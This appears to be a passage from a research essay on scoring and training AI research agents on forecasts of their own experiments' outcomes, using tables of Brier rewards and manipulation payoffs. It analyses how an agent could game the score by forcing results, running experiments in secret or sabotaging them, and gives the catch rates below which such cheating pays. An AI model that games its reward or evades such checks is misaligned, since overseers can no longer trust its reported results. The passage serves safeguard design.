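Even a forecaster who knows the true effect of every change can't earn a perfect score, because each measurement is noisy. The table gives the highest expected Brier reward for such a forecaster when success means a measured average gain of at least one point. It assumes the same 1.5-point noise in each run and a known score for the old recipe.

| True gain | 1 run | Average of 9 runs | Average of 25 runs |
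|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 points | 0.75 | 0.76 | 0.77 |
| 1.5 points | 0.77 | 0.87 | 0.95 |
| 3 points | 0.92 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

With one run and a true gain of 1.5 points, a forecaster who knows the true gain scores only 0.02 more than one who says 50%. A laboratory that tested every change once could easily conclude that a good forecaster was useless. More runs help when the true gain is well away from the threshold, but they use more compute and barely help when the gain is close to the threshold. The laboratory can estimate the noise before it starts and judge agents against the best attainable score instead of 1. It could also score forecasts of the gain's size, which avoids the threshold but not the noise.

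### How much the score should count

A forecast score would usually sit beside other rewards, such as a flat reward for carrying out the registered design properly. Let w be the weight on the forecast score and g the amount by which some manipulation raises that score. Let c be what the manipulation costs the agent, r the chance that the laboratory catches it, and L what the agent loses if caught. Manipulation then pays on average when

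w × g > c + r × L.

Suppose the flat reward is 1, the agent loses everything if caught, and manipulation carries no other penalty. An agent that gives a change a 50% chance of working gains up to 0.25 by forcing the result, so g is 0.25 and L is 1 + w. The last column below multiplies the weight by 0.04, the informed forecaster's earlier advantage per experiment over one who knew only the base rate.

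| Weight on the forecast score | Forcing the result pays if the chance of being caught is below | Extra reward for the informed forecaster |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2.3% | 0.004 |
| 0.25 | 5% | 0.01 |
| 1 | 12.5% | 0.04 |
| 10 | 22.7% | 0.4 |

If the laboratory re-runs 5% of experiments and a re-run always exposes manipulation, it can safely give forecasts a weight of up to 0.25. If re-runs expose only half of all manipulation, the limit falls to about 0.11. Lowering the weight also shrinks the reward for good forecasting, and at every weight a manipulator gains about six times as much as an informed forecaster. Changing the weight therefore can't make honest forecasting more rewarding than cheating, but a low enough weight can make the gain from cheating smaller than the expected loss of the agent's other rewards.

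The calculation assumes an agent that acts on its average reward, but training produces such an agent only gradually. If the laboratory catches one manipulation in 40, training will reinforce many successful manipulations before it punishes any. The laboratory should therefore stay well below the limit, or re-run more experiments early in training.

Under standard GRPO, giving the forecast score a small weight can also fail to limit its influence. If every attempt in a group receives the same flat reward, the attempts differ only in their forecast scores, and dividing by the group's standard deviation cancels the weight. This is another reason to use Dr. GRPO.

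Charging for computing time raises the cost c and discourages secret runs. If each training run costs the agent 0.01, a secret copy of 25 runs costs 0.25, which is more than the 0.19 the agent gains at a weight of 1. But the charge doesn't discourage sabotage, because a program that fails early uses less computing time.

### Training, filtering or only measuring

The least risky option is for a laboratory to record and settle the forecasts without training on the score or letting anything else depend on it. The score then gives the agent no reason to sabotage an experiment or run it in secret. The laboratory still learns how well the agent forecasts, how often runs crash and how often re-runs disagree, which it would need to know to choose a weight for the score in training. The drawback is that the agent also has no reason to forecast carefully.

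Records kept to measure forecasts can become training data without anyone deciding that they should. Bisht and colleagues suggest training later systems on the registry, because it would contain the failures that journals leave out. That is a good use for the results, but a model trained on the registry may memorize how the registered experiments turned out, so its forecasts of those experiments would no longer measure its judgment.

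The laboratory could also use the forecasts to decide which claims to trust. Suppose that in the example of 100 changes, the 20 that work have a true gain of three points, the others have none, and the laboratory tests each change once. Of the 20 changes that the informed forecaster thought promising, about 13 would show a gain of at least one point, and 84% of those gains would be real. Of the other 80, about 25 would show such a gain, and 29% of those would be real. The laboratory could provisionally accept the 13 and use its re-runs on the 25, which would include about seven good changes.

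This requires forecasts that separate good changes from bad ones, and it has to beat simpler alternatives such as Liu's one-sentence 5% rule, which needs no forecasting record. A filter can also put pressure on the agent indirectly, if developers keep whichever version has the most claims accepted. Smith found that picking the highest scorer from independent attempts produced programs that did well on the selection benchmark but not on a held-out test, even though no agent had iterated on its score.

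Of these options, only training on the score gives the agent a direct reason to forecast better, and models trained on news events and published experiments improved. It is also the only option that needs every safeguard to work at once, because the agent will learn to exploit any that fails. The laboratory could reduce that risk by training the agent on other people's finished experiments and only measuring its forecasts of its own experiments.
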